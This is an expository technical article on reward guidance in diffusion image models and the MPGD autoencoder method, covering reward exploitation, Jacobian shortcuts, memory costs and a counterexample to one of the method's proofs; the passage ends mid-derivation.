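# Passing diffusion guidance updates through an autoencoder: realism and reward exploitation

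## Why do reward gradients spoil images, and why try an autoencoder?

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. On its own, it produces images like those in its training data. Users often want something more specific, such as a face resembling a given photograph or a scene in the style of a given painting. Reward guidance can do this without retraining the model. At each step, a second network scores the unfinished image, and the sampling program changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the score.

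Following reward gradients often raises an image's score while making the image look worse. This is reward exploitation, which most papers call "reward hacking", where the score rises without a matching rise in whatever its designers meant it to measure. One proposed remedy passes each change through an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other rebuilds it. A network that learned to rebuild photographs should have trouble rebuilding anything very unlike a photograph, so the changes that survive should be realistic, though they may not be.

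### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training begins by spoiling images. Take a clean image $x$, written as a long list of pixel values, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at $t=0$ to about 0 at $t=T$, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise in a given mixture. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so each prediction, written $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ for short, also yields a guess at the finished picture, the clean estimate:

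$$x_{0|t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)$$

For a perfectly trained network, this equals the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is (Tweedie's formula). The average is blurry early in sampling, when it includes many different images, and becomes almost identical to the final image near the end.

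Sampling runs the mixing backwards. At every step the sampler computes the clean estimate and then mixes a slightly smaller amount of noise back in. For DDIM, a common sampler, the simplest version of the step is

$$x_{t-1} = \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + x_{0|t}\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

and after 50 or 100 such steps no noise remains.

### Adding a reward

Any differentiable score of an image can serve as a reward. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata et al., 2024), which proposed the autoencoder remedy, guides faces with a face-recognition network and style with Gram matrices, which summarize an image's texture. Papers usually work with a guidance loss $L(x;y)$, the negative of the reward, where $x$ is the image and $y$ is the target face or style. Guidance aims to sample from the model's distribution reweighted towards low loss, $p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\exp(-L(x;y))$.

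Doing this exactly would require, at each step, the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(-L(x;y))\mid x_t]$. That is an average over every clean image compatible with the present noisy one, and nobody can compute it for real images. Classifier guidance avoids the average by training a special classifier on noisy images, which can then score $x_t$ directly, but each diffusion model and each new condition needs a new classifier. Training-free guidance takes an off-the-shelf network that has only ever processed clean images and applies it to the clean estimate:

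$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t} L(x_{0|t};\,y)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the step size. Since $x_{0|t}$ depends on $x_t$ through the diffusion network, computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the reward network and then the diffusion network. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats both methods as one scheme with different approximations of the intractable term.

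Using the clean estimate is worth the extra step, as Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. They trained two classifiers to recognize female faces in small celebrity photographs, one on clean images and one on images with diffusion noise. The clean-trained classifier fell to random guessing before a quarter of the noise steps had passed, but recovered high accuracy when given the clean estimate instead of the noisy image. Its gradients also became steadier from one step to the next but stayed more erratic than those of the noise-trained classifier, so a classifier can label an image correctly and still give a poor direction for changing it.

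### Where the gradient goes wrong

A change to an image's pixels that is too small for a person to notice can greatly change a classifier's output. An attacker finds such a change by following the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels, and reward guidance follows the same kind of gradient. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) draw this parallel in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* and try to prove that training-free guidance is more vulnerable to this problem than classifier guidance.

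Shen and colleagues' argument is about smoothness. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$, so when $K$ is small, an attacker can't change the output much with a small perturbation. They prove that if a loss is bounded by $C$, however jagged it is, averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ around each image gives a loss that is Lipschitz with constant $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma_t^2)}$. The gradient of the averaged loss is also Lipschitz, with a constant that they print as $2C/\sigma_t$, although the integral in their proof comes to $2C/\sigma_t^2$. A classifier trained on noisy images roughly approximates the averaged loss and so benefits from the smoothing, but an off-the-shelf classifier has no such bound.

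The proof only gives an upper bound on the sensitivity of one kind of network, and doesn't establish how sensitive any particular off-the-shelf network is. The bound also grows without limit as $\sigma_t$ goes to zero, so it is weak in the last steps of sampling, where fine detail appears.

The evidence for the rest of the claim is pictorial. Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds, with no diffusion model involved, and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced something visibly like the bird, while an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable. They also plotted the classifier's loss during guided sampling towards "indigo bird" and found that it reached low levels even in a run where the guidance had failed. This second observation matters more for what follows, because it means the optimization was working even though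 the picture did not become an indigo bird.

To address this, they averaged the gradient over ten copies of the clean estimate, each randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly blanked. The bird's colour and shape then began to appear. They acknowledge that removing adversarial gradients entirely would require further training.

Work on fine-tuning, where the reward permanently changes the diffusion model's weights, supports the same conclusion. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one preference model and tracked how far a tiny worst-case change to the generated images could lower the reward. The sharper the reward became in this sense, the worse the images scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Both quantities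 drift during a single training process, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that sharpness damages the images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic, artifact-heavy images with high scores across a wide range of rewards.

Two papers from mid-2026 revise the diagnosis. The first, *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026), examines the clean estimate. The formula for $x_{0|t}$ divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is close to zero early in sampling, so a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the estimated image, and the reward gradient starts from that wrong image. A network that predicts the clean image directly avoids this division. To isolate the effect, Lee and Lee trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted, using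 points along two crossed lines embedded in a 512-dimensional space, and guided them all with the same strength. When the networks predicted the clean point directly, 93.3 percent of samples ended near the lines, compared with 0.5 percent when they predicted noise.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that exploitation appears even without a neural reward. Their data follow a Gaussian distribution, and their reward is a smooth function, the negative squared distance to a target point. They replace the intractable average over clean images with a single random draw, and in this Gaussian case the resulting guidance depends on the noisy image only through the clean estimate. Along a direction in which the data have variance $\sigma^2$, with guidance strength $\lambda$ and $s=\lambda\sigma^2$, exact guidance should multiply the variance by $1/(1+2s)$, but the approximation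 multiplies it by $e^{-2s}$. At $s=1$, the approximation leaves 14 percent of the variance instead of the correct 33 percent, and it moves the mean about 8 percent beyond the target instead of two thirds of the way to it. Using more draws helps very slowly, since the distance between the result for $k$ draws and the result for one grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$.

They then guided FLUX.1 with a reward that measures how blue an image is. A fox in a sweater lost its orange fur as the whole image turned blue. With a reward for brightness inside a circle at the top right, the guidance removed a welder who was in the way. Weakening the guidance early on, when the clean estimate is still uncertain, preserved both the orange fur and the welder. These are single illustrative images, so they don't show how often this happens. Still, adversarial sensitivity can hardly be the only cause if a mean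 over colour channels also spoils images. It remains a plausible cause for neural rewards, and the overshoot adds to it.

### The image manifold and the autoencoder

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. Filling in that list at random almost always gives static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all such lists. Close to any one image, the surface is nearly flat, and the directions along it form the tangent space.

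Any guidance update then splits into two parts. The tangent component moves along the surface and turns one plausible image into another, for example by rotating the head or warming the light. The off-manifold component leaves the surface and adds patterns that no photograph contains. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs with 3,072 numbers each. By that estimate, a random direction would have about 4 percent of its squared length in the tangent space and the rest off the manifold. Reward gradients are not random directions, but nothing in an off-the-shelf reward network confines them to the tangent space.

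An update that moves an image off the manifold adds patterns that do not belong in the picture and makes later diffusion steps less accurate. He and colleagues show, under the simplifying assumption that the manifold is a flat subspace, that noisy images at step $t$ concentrate in a thin shell around a scaled copy of it. The diffusion network was trained only on points near that shell. If an update pushes $x_t$ off the shell, the network receives an input unlike its training data, so its noise prediction gets worse, and so does the next clean estimate. He and colleagues observe that earlier guidance methods needed finely tuned step sizes, repeated re-noising or many steps to control this problem.

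An autoencoder gives a practical way to work with the image manifold, which nobody can write down explicitly. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ to a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns the latent back into an image. Both train together on real images to make $D(E(x))$ close to $x$. The latent is too small to encode arbitrary noise, so the pair has to use it to encode the ways real images differ from one another. If the decoder's range, the set of all images it can produce, coincided with the image manifold, an update that went through the autoencoder could not leave the manifold. The method of He and colleagues builds on this idea, and its guarantee assumes a perfect autoencoder.

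The autoencoder's role depends on the kind of diffusion model. A pixel-space model denoises pixels directly and has no autoencoder, so filtering the guidance update through one requires a suitable autoencoder that has already been trained. Shen and colleagues had none for a model of human motion. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion has a built-in autoencoder. It starts from a noisy latent $z_T$, denoises in latent space, and decodes the final latent once at the end. Its clean estimate $z_{0|t}$ is also a latent, so a reward that scores images needs the decoder at every guidance step to compute $L(D(z_{0|t});y)$, and the gradient passes back through the decoder to the latent. This setup has no added filter, and every finished image lies in the decoder's range with or without guidance.

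### Regularizer or disguise

The autoencoder can be read as a regularizer that removes the off-manifold component of the guidance update, where adversarial patterns are found, so that the reward acts through realistic changes. The bottleneck argument of He and colleagues supports this reading, as does Shen and colleagues' description of gradients with no recognizable structure.

On the other reading, the optimization pressure remains. The gradient now passes through the decoder, and it can still push towards whichever decodable image scores highest. That image may be unrealistic, or it may be realistic but score well for the wrong reason. Attacks that search an autoencoder's latent space for images that fool a classifier rely on this. The autoencoder would then change the exploitation from visible noise to something that looks more like a picture. The overshoot that Dandapanthula and Boffi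 derive fits this reading better, because it needs no off-manifold component. Their Gaussian data fill the whole space, and the guided samples still move too far and cluster too tightly.

Both readings can be partly true. An autoencoder might remove high-frequency static but not help with the blue fox. The reward score rises under either reading, and the absence of visible noise is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires a judge that played no part in the guidance.

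Lee and Lee come close to such a test with 143 species of birds. They guided several models with one classifier and scored the results with another. They also compared the images with real photographs of each target species using a version of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are statistically more similar. DiT, a latent diffusion model that predicts noise, reached 29.6 percent accuracy under strong guidance, and JiT-H, a pixel-space model that predicts the clean image, reached 26.0 percent. Yet DiT's images were further from the real photographs, with a distance of 36.7 against JiT-H's 30.6. DiT's individual images did well on precision, a measure of realism, but they lacked variety, with the same poses and dark backgrounds recurring across a species. Lee and Lee attribute the gap to the prediction target, and the models also differ in architecture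 and in whether they use an autoencoder, so the comparison does not show that the decoder is responsible. But DiT's images all passed through a decoder, and the guidance still settled on a few patterns that classifiers score highly.

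## How is a guidance update passed through an autoencoder?

Unlike ordinary guidance, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), the method of He and colleagues, applies the reward gradient to the clean estimate instead of the noisy image, which saves a backward pass through the diffusion network. It can also send that gradient through an autoencoder, which partly replaces the filtering lost by skipping the backward pass.

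### The shortcut

When ordinary training-free guidance backpropagates through the diffusion network, it multiplies the reward gradient by the denoiser Jacobian. This matrix describes how the clean estimate $x_{0|t}$ responds to small changes in the noisy image $x_t$.

MPGD leaves this matrix out. At each step $t$, the sampling program for a pixel-space model does the following:

1. It runs the diffusion network once on $x_t$ to predict the noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and computes the clean estimate $x_{0|t}$ from it.
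2. It scores the clean estimate and moves it down the guidance loss, with step size $c_t$:
$$x_{0|t}\leftarrow x_{0|t}-c_t\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}}L(x_{0|t};y)$$
3. It carries out the usual DDIM step with the edited clean estimate in place of the original one, which gives the next noisy image $x_{t-1}$.

When the program mixes noise back in, it can also replace part of the predicted noise with fresh random noise. It reuses the noise prediction from the start of the step, so guidance doesn't require running the diffusion network again. The program can also take several gradient steps on the same clean estimate, each of which needs only the reward network.

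Differentiating the formula for the clean estimate shows what the shortcut omits:

$$J_{\text{denoiser}}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;J_\epsilon$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_\epsilon$ is the derivative of the network's noise prediction with respect to $x_t$. MPGD keeps the first term and drops the second. He and colleagues bound how much this changes one step. With $c_t=\rho_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}\bar\alpha_t}$, the MPGD sample lies within $\kappa\rho_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ of the sample from ordinary guidance, where $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the size of the reward gradient times the network's derivative. They argue that $\kappa$ approaches zero late in sampling. The bound is weak early on, since at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$ it is about $10\,\kappa\rho_t$.

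Their argument about $\kappa$ also assumes that the reward gradient runs along the image manifold. When it doesn't, the two methods can give completely different results. Suppose clean images never vary along some direction. Any variation of $x_t$ along it must then be noise. A perfect network predicts this noise exactly, so its prediction has derivative $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ along that direction, and the two terms in the formula cancel. Ordinary guidance with a perfect network would therefore remove this part of the reward gradient, while the shortcut passes it on in full. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the same point for data confined to a linear subspace, where a gradient taken through the denoiser preserves the subspace but one applied directly does not.

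So pixel-space MPGD needs its autoencoder partly because it does not use the diffusion network to filter the guidance update. Real diffusion networks are imperfect filters, since ordinary guidance uses them and still produces off-manifold patterns.

### Filtering the update in pixel space

He and colleagues give two ways to add an autoencoder to the guidance step of a pixel-space model. Both use a separately trained autoencoder (a VQGAN in their experiments) and leave the rest of the sampling loop unchanged.

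MPGD-AE scores the reconstruction of the clean estimate:

$$x_{0|t}\leftarrow x_{0|t}-c_t\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}}L\big(D(E(x_{0|t}));y\big)$$

The program encodes the clean estimate, decodes the latent, scores the decoded image, and backpropagates from the score through the decoder and then the encoder to the pixels. If a pattern of pixel changes doesn't change the latent, it can't affect the reconstruction, so the gradient doesn't push towards it. The program never replaces the clean estimate with its reconstruction, so the autoencoder filters only the update and doesn't remove anything already in the estimate.

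MPGD-Z updates the latent instead:

$$z=E(x_{0|t}),\qquad z'=z-c_t\,\nabla_z L(D(z);y),\qquad x_{0|t}\leftarrow D(z')$$

In this form the clean estimate itself makes the round trip. No practical autoencoder rebuilds an image perfectly, so even with a zero gradient, each projected step would replace the estimate with a slightly degraded copy. He and colleagues correct for this by recording the round-trip error before the update, $\Delta=x_{0|t}-D(z)$, and adding it back after decoding:

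$$x_{0|t}\leftarrow D(z')+\Delta = x_{0|t}+\big(D(z')-D(z)\big)$$

On the right-hand side, the program decodes the latent before and after the change and adds the difference between the two images to the original estimate. The image stays the same where the latent doesn't change, and fine detail that the autoencoder can't store, such as individual hairs, survives.

But the corrected result generally lies outside the decoder's range, since it is a decoded image plus a remainder that the decoder failed to reproduce. The correction also restores damage along with real detail such as hair. If an earlier step left adversarial static in the clean estimate and the encoder didn't encode it, the static is part of $\Delta$ and is added back. The autoencoder won't remove this static, though the diffusion network may do so at the next step.

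He and colleagues describe the correction as a regularization term that penalizes the squared distance between the clean estimate and its reconstruction. This description is puzzling because a descent step on that penalty, with a positive weight, would pull the estimate towards its reconstruction, whereas adding $\Delta$ back keeps the two apart. The formula for the update is still clear without the description.

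To save time, He and colleagues apply the projection in only about a fifth of the steps, while $t$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is pure noise and 0 is the finished image. The remaining steps use the unfiltered reward gradient, including the last stretch, where they observed that unprojected MPGD drifted moderately from the model's distribution. The images they label MPGD-AE therefore come from a mixture of filtered and unfiltered guidance.

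### A two-pixel example

Suppose images have only two pixels, and both are equally bright in every realistic image. Realistic images then form a line in the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The decoder multiplies the latent, a single number, by $u$. The encoder is the decoder's transpose, so it takes the dot product of the image with $u$.

Now suppose the reward gradient is $g=(3,1)$, so the score rises fastest when the first pixel brightens three times as much as the second. Backpropagating through the decoder turns this into a latent gradient of $(3+1)/\sqrt2=2\sqrt2$, and decoding that gives $(2,2)$. The autoencoder has split the gradient into two perpendicular parts:

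$$(3,1)=(2,2)+(1,-1)$$

The filter keeps the part $(2,2)$, which brightens both pixels equally, and removes the part $(1,-1)$, which would make them differ. The two parts have squared lengths of 8 and 2, so the filter keeps 80 percent of the gradient's squared length.

That figure would be the same whether the user wanted brightening or it was a quirk of the reward network. The encoder and decoder only determine which changes look like differences between real images, and a brighter image is as realistic as a darker one. The fox that Dandapanthula and Boffi's reward turned blue is similar, because a decoder can easily produce a shift in overall colour. The percentage depends on the gradient, and a gradient of $(1,-1)$ alone would vanish.

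The same example illustrates the residual correction. A clean estimate of $(1.5,\,0.5)$ is slightly off the line. Its reconstruction is $(1,1)$, so its round-trip error is $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. A step of size 0.5 up the reward moves the reconstruction to $(2,2)$, which would be the result of MPGD-Z without the correction. Adding the error back gives $(2.5,\,1.5)$, which is as far off the line as the original estimate. MPGD-AE gives the same result because it adds $0.5 \times (2,2) = (1,1)$ to the original estimate.

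The agreement depends on the encoder being the decoder's transpose. Write $J_E$ and $J_D$ for the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. For small steps, MPGD-AE moves the image along $J_E^\top J_D^\top g$ and MPGD-Z moves it along $J_DJ_D^\top g$. The MPGD-AE update consists of patterns the encoder is sensitive to, while the MPGD-Z update consists of patterns the decoder can produce. Suppose the encoder used only the first pixel and multiplied it by $\sqrt2$. It would still reconstruct every image on the line perfectly, and MPGD-Z would still move along $(2,2)$, but MPGD-AE would move along $(4,0)$, which leaves the line.

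MPGD-Z has its own distortion because the decoder's scale affects the update twice, once when the gradient is passed back to the latent and again when the latent is decoded to pixels. If the decoder multiplied the latent by $2u$ instead of $u$, and the encoder halved its output to match, the MPGD-AE update would stay at $(2,2)$ but the MPGD-Z update would become $(8,8)$. A real decoder responds more strongly to some latent changes than to others, so the MPGD-Z update is weighted towards changes that have large effects on the pixels. The term "projection" is exact for this two-pixel autoencoder but only approximate for a trained one.

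### Guidance inside a latent diffusion model

A latent diffusion model already works in the autoencoder's latent space, so the variant for these models, MPGD-LDM, needs no encoder. The program computes the clean latent $z_{0|t}$, decodes it to obtain a score, and updates the latent:

$$z_{0|t}\leftarrow z_{0|t}-c_t\,\nabla_{z_{0|t}}L(D(z_{0|t});y)$$

It then mixes noise into the latent and goes on to the next step. It uses the decoded image only for scoring, so there is no round-trip error to add back. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) applies MPGD to latent diffusion models. It follows He and colleagues in relying on the built-in autoencoder to keep the gradient in the tangent space, but the claim that the autoencoder does this depends on their idealized assumptions.

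Ordinary guidance of a latent model multiplies three factors. In terms of a reward $R$, with $x=D(z_{0|t})$, the gradient with respect to the noisy latent is

$$\nabla_{z_t}R=\left(\frac{\partial z_{0|t}}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_{0|t}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x R$$

The computation runs from right to left, starting with the reward gradient $\nabla_x R$, which has one number for every colour value in the decoded image. This gradient contains whatever adversarial patterns the reward network is sensitive to.

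The transposed decoder Jacobian then converts the pixel gradient into a latent gradient. For each number in the latent, it multiplies the change that number would cause in each pixel by the reward gradient at that pixel, then sums the results. Any part of the pixel gradient that is orthogonal to every change the decoder can make locally contributes nothing to the latent gradient. The program never constructs this matrix. *ViRDM* (2026), a method for training video generators, explains that backpropagation directly computes the product of a transposed Jacobian and a given gradient, an operation called a vector–Jacobian product.

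The last factor is the denoiser Jacobian, which carries the gradient from the clean latent to the noisy one. For an ideal denoiser it has a statistical meaning, which *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) derives from Tweedie's formula. In the notation used here,

$$\frac{\partial z_{0|t}}{\partial z_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_0\mid z_t)$$

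where the covariance describes how the clean latents compatible with the present noisy latent differ from one another. Multiplying by it strengthens the reward gradient along directions that are still undecided and weakens it along directions that are already settled. It also couples parts of the image that vary together, so that a push on one eye's colour carries over to the other eye.

MPGD-LDM drops this factor without replacing it. The decoder Jacobian still restricts the update to changes the decoder can make, but the update no longer reflects which of those changes are plausible given the image so far. Ordinary guidance in a latent model already passes through the decoder, so dropping the factor leaves less filtering than before, whereas in a pixel-space model the added autoencoder substitutes for the lost filter.

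The effect of dropping the denoiser's Jacobian depends on how accurate that Jacobian was. The ideal Jacobian is a scaled covariance matrix, so it is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues and never reverses a direction. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) found that a trained denoiser's Jacobian was far from symmetric and had a negative eigenvalue, which reverses updates along the corresponding direction. It also found that such deviations do harm when diffusion models reconstruct images from degraded measurements. Dropping the Jacobian therefore removes some errors along with the useful filtering.

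Several recent methods are designed to keep some of the benefit with less computation. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) keeps the denoiser Jacobian but evaluates it only at intervals. *VaLoP* (2026) computes one vector–Jacobian product per step, and its faster version replaces that product with a correction from a small trained network. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) instead uses the denoiser itself as an approximate projection after a gradient step, without an auxiliary autoencoder.

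### Time and memory

Backpropagation uses a lot of memory because the program has to keep each layer's intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. *RadAG* (2026) notes that ordinary guidance of a latent model stores activations for the reward network, the decoder and every block of the diffusion network at every step. He et al. timed their variants against FreeDoM, an earlier method that backpropagates through the diffusion network. They used 50 steps on an RTX 3090 graphics card for the face experiments and 100 steps of Stable Diffusion on an A100 for the style experiments.

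| Task | Method | Backpropagates through | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, pixel model | No guidance | – | 3.41 | – |
| | FreeDoM | reward, diffusion network | 10.65 | – |
| | MPGD, no autoencoder | reward | 5.82 | – |
| | MPGD-AE | reward, decoder, encoder | 7.78 | – |
| | MPGD-Z | reward, decoder | 6.93 | – |
| Style, latent model | No guidance | – | 13.89 | 10.80 GB |
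| | FreeDoM | reward, decoder, diffusion network | 26.50 | 17.30 GB |
| | MPGD-LDM | reward, decoder | 19.83 | 15.53 GB |

On faces, guidance with FreeDoM adds 7.2 seconds to unguided sampling, and the MPGD shortcut adds 2.4 seconds. Some of that gap may come from FreeDoM's design, which also repeats guided steps at some noise levels, rather than from the shortcut. MPGD-Z is a little faster than MPGD-AE, probably because it doesn't backpropagate through the encoder, although it has to decode a second time.

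The autoencoder adds little time in the table largely because MPGD-AE projects only some of the steps. If it projected about 10 of the 50 steps, those projections added roughly two seconds. At the same time per step, projecting all 50 would add nearly ten seconds and bring the total to about 15.6 seconds, well above FreeDoM's, so MPGD-AE would probably lose its speed advantage.

Memory use in the latent model shows a similar pattern. MPGD-LDM needs 4.7 GB more than unguided sampling, and FreeDoM needs 6.5 GB more. Leaving out the diffusion network's backward pass saves under 2 GB. The decoder and reward network account for nearly three quarters of FreeDoM's extra memory.

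With larger models and images, both parts become a problem. *GLASS Flows* (2025) describes reward guidance of a text-to-image model that ran out of memory on graphics cards with 80 GB. It became feasible after the image was reduced from 768 by 1360 pixels to 676 by 676, less than half as many, to reduce the load on the decoder's output stage, and the denoiser, the largest network, was left out of the backward pass, as in MPGD. Every sampler tested could then raise the score of ImageReward, a model of human preference, arbitrarily high, and artifacts appeared at high guidance strength. Passing the gradient through the decoder at each guided step did not prevent these artifacts.

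### Why video decoders are harder

The shortcut removes the diffusion network from the backward pass but leaves the decoder in it, and for video the decoder alone can require too much memory. *Euphonium* (Zhong, Lian and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same three-factor chain in training HunyuanVideo, a generator with 14 billion parameters, and identifies the decoder Jacobian as the bottleneck. Video autoencoders compress by a factor of 8 in height, 8 in width and 4 in time, so each latent position stands for 256 pixel positions. A clip of 81 frames at 640 by 640 pixels, the size used for evaluation, decodes to about 100 million numbers. Backpropagating through the decoder requires storing dense activations for the entire clip, which exceeded the memory of the training hardware.

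*ChopGrad* (2026) explains that video decoders process a video in groups of frames and cache features from earlier groups for use in later ones. During generation, this uses less memory than processing all frames together. During backpropagation, however, the gradient from a late frame runs back through the cached features of every earlier group, so stored activations accumulate. *ChopGrad* limits memory use by cutting off the gradient after a fixed number of previous groups, but the gradient then ignores how a late frame depends on much earlier ones.

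A program can also save memory by computing the vector–Jacobian products of the reward network, decoder and generator one at a time, freeing the memory used for each before starting the next, instead of recording all three as one computation. *ViRDM* does this during training, but reports that the full decoder of Wan, an open video model, still exceeded memory by itself. Substituting a lightweight decoder brought peak memory for the complete update to 48.3 GB. In guidance, a substitute decoder would also change the filter, because the update would follow the directions that the small decoder can produce, while the full decoder renders the finished video.

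It is also possible to avoid the backward pass altogether. Besides saving memory, this might reduce exploitation, since *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) regards gradient-based optimization as more prone to reward hacking than gradient-free optimization. Zhong and colleagues tried a standard gradient-free estimate. They shifted the noisy latent by a small random amount $\sigma z$ in one direction and then the opposite one, decoded and scored both videos, and used the difference in score to estimate the gradient:

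$$\hat g=\frac{F(z_t+\sigma z)-F(z_t-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z$$

Here $F$ denoises, decodes and scores. Each pair of videos gives the slope along only one random direction in a high-dimensional latent, so the estimate is extremely noisy. With one pair per step, the videos collapsed into block-shaped noise. Zhong and colleagues judged that an acceptable estimate would take ten or more pairs, and therefore dozens of decoded videos, at every step. They instead trained a reward model that takes the latent as input, so guidance no longer needs the decoder.

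## Under what conditions does the autoencoder keep an image realistic?

Besides their bound on the shortcut, He and colleagues prove two theorems and two propositions about when guided images stay on the image manifold, $M$. Together, the proofs use three idealizations. The first is that the manifold is flat, meaning $M$ is a $k$-dimensional linear subspace of the $d$-dimensional pixel space, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The second is that the diffusion network is optimal, meaning it recovers exactly the noise in any noisy image. The third is that the autoencoder is perfect, meaning $D(E(x))=x$ for every image $x$ on $M$, $E(D(z))=z$ for every latent $z$, and decoding all possible lists of $k$ numbers gives exactly $M$.

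### Distance from the manifold

Theorem 1 is about the noisy images. If the gradient of the guidance loss at the clean estimate runs along $M$, then the next noisy image $x_{t-1}$ lies, with high probability, very close to the shell

$$M_{t-1}=\left\{x:\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,M\big)=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})(d-k)}\right\}$$

The diffusion network's training images lie near this thin shell. For a 256 by 256 colour image and a small $k$, the distance from the manifold typically varies by less than 0.2 percent.

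No network can be optimal in the sense used here, because it would have to recover the true noise every time and so finish the picture in a single step. Even the best clean estimate is an average of many images. Theorem 1 still holds because any average of points in a flat subspace also lies in that subspace. The best trainable network's clean estimate is therefore still on $M$, and its noise prediction is wrong only along $M$. The perpendicular part, which alone determines the distance from $M$, is correct.

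But Theorem 1 covers only the distance from $M$, and a step of any length along $M$ leaves that distance unchanged. A flat subspace has no edge, so in the two-pixel example, where realistic images are equally bright in both pixels, the image $(1000,1000)$ lies on the line just as $(1,1)$ does. A flat subspace also contains the average of any two of its points, so if photographs formed one, a double exposure of a face and a truck would count as realistic.

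### A gap in the proof for MPGD-AE

Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient lies in the tangent space of the manifold $M$. Theorem 2 is meant to show that the gradient of $L(D(E(x_{0|t}));y)$ does so if the autoencoder is perfect. Together, the theorems would guarantee that MPGD-AE, which scores the reconstruction of the clean estimate, keeps every noisy image near its shell.

The MPGD-AE update, $J_E^\top J_D^\top g$ for a reward gradient $g$, is a combination of the rows of the encoder's Jacobian $J_E$. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian $J_D$ span the tangent space, since they are the changes the decoder can make. So the theorem holds if the rows of $J_E$ span the same space as the columns of $J_D$.

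He and colleagues try to show this in two lemmas. In Lemma 3, they differentiate $E(D(z))=z$ to get $J_EJ_D=I$. In Lemma 4, they infer from this that the two spans coincide. The equation implies that each row of $J_E$ has a dot product of 1 with the matching column of $J_D$ and 0 with the other columns. But they then write each column as a rescaled copy of the matching row, which doesn't follow, because two vectors can have a dot product of 1 and point in different directions.

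The following counterexample appears in none of the papers discussed here. Let images have two pixels, and let the second pixel be 0 in every realistic image, so that $M$ is the horizontal axis. Take the decoder $D(z)=(z,0)$ and the encoder $E(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_2$. Their Jacobians are

$$J_D=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_EJ_D=1$$

Encoding and decoding $(a,0)$ returns $(a,0)$, and decoding and encoding any $z$ returns $z$. The decoder's range is exactly $M$, and $M$ is flat, so this autoencoder is perfect by the definition above. Now suppose the reward gradient is $g=(1,0)$, which already runs along $M$. The MPGD-AE update is

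$$J_E^\top J_D^\top g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-manifold component makes up four fifths of the filtered gradient's squared length. The unfiltered gradient had no off-manifold component, so guidance without the autoencoder would have kept the image more realistic.

The score also becomes misleading. A small step $\delta\,(1,2)$ raises the latent by $\delta+4\delta=5\delta$, so the first pixel of the reconstruction brightens by $5\delta$. MPGD-AE scores the reconstruction, so the score rises with it. But the first pixel of the actual image brightens by only $\delta$, and the second pixel now has a value that no realistic image has.

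A stronger condition on the encoder repairs Theorem 2. The Moore–Penrose inverse of the decoder's Jacobian is

$$J_D^{+}=(J_D^\top J_D)^{-1}J_D^\top$$

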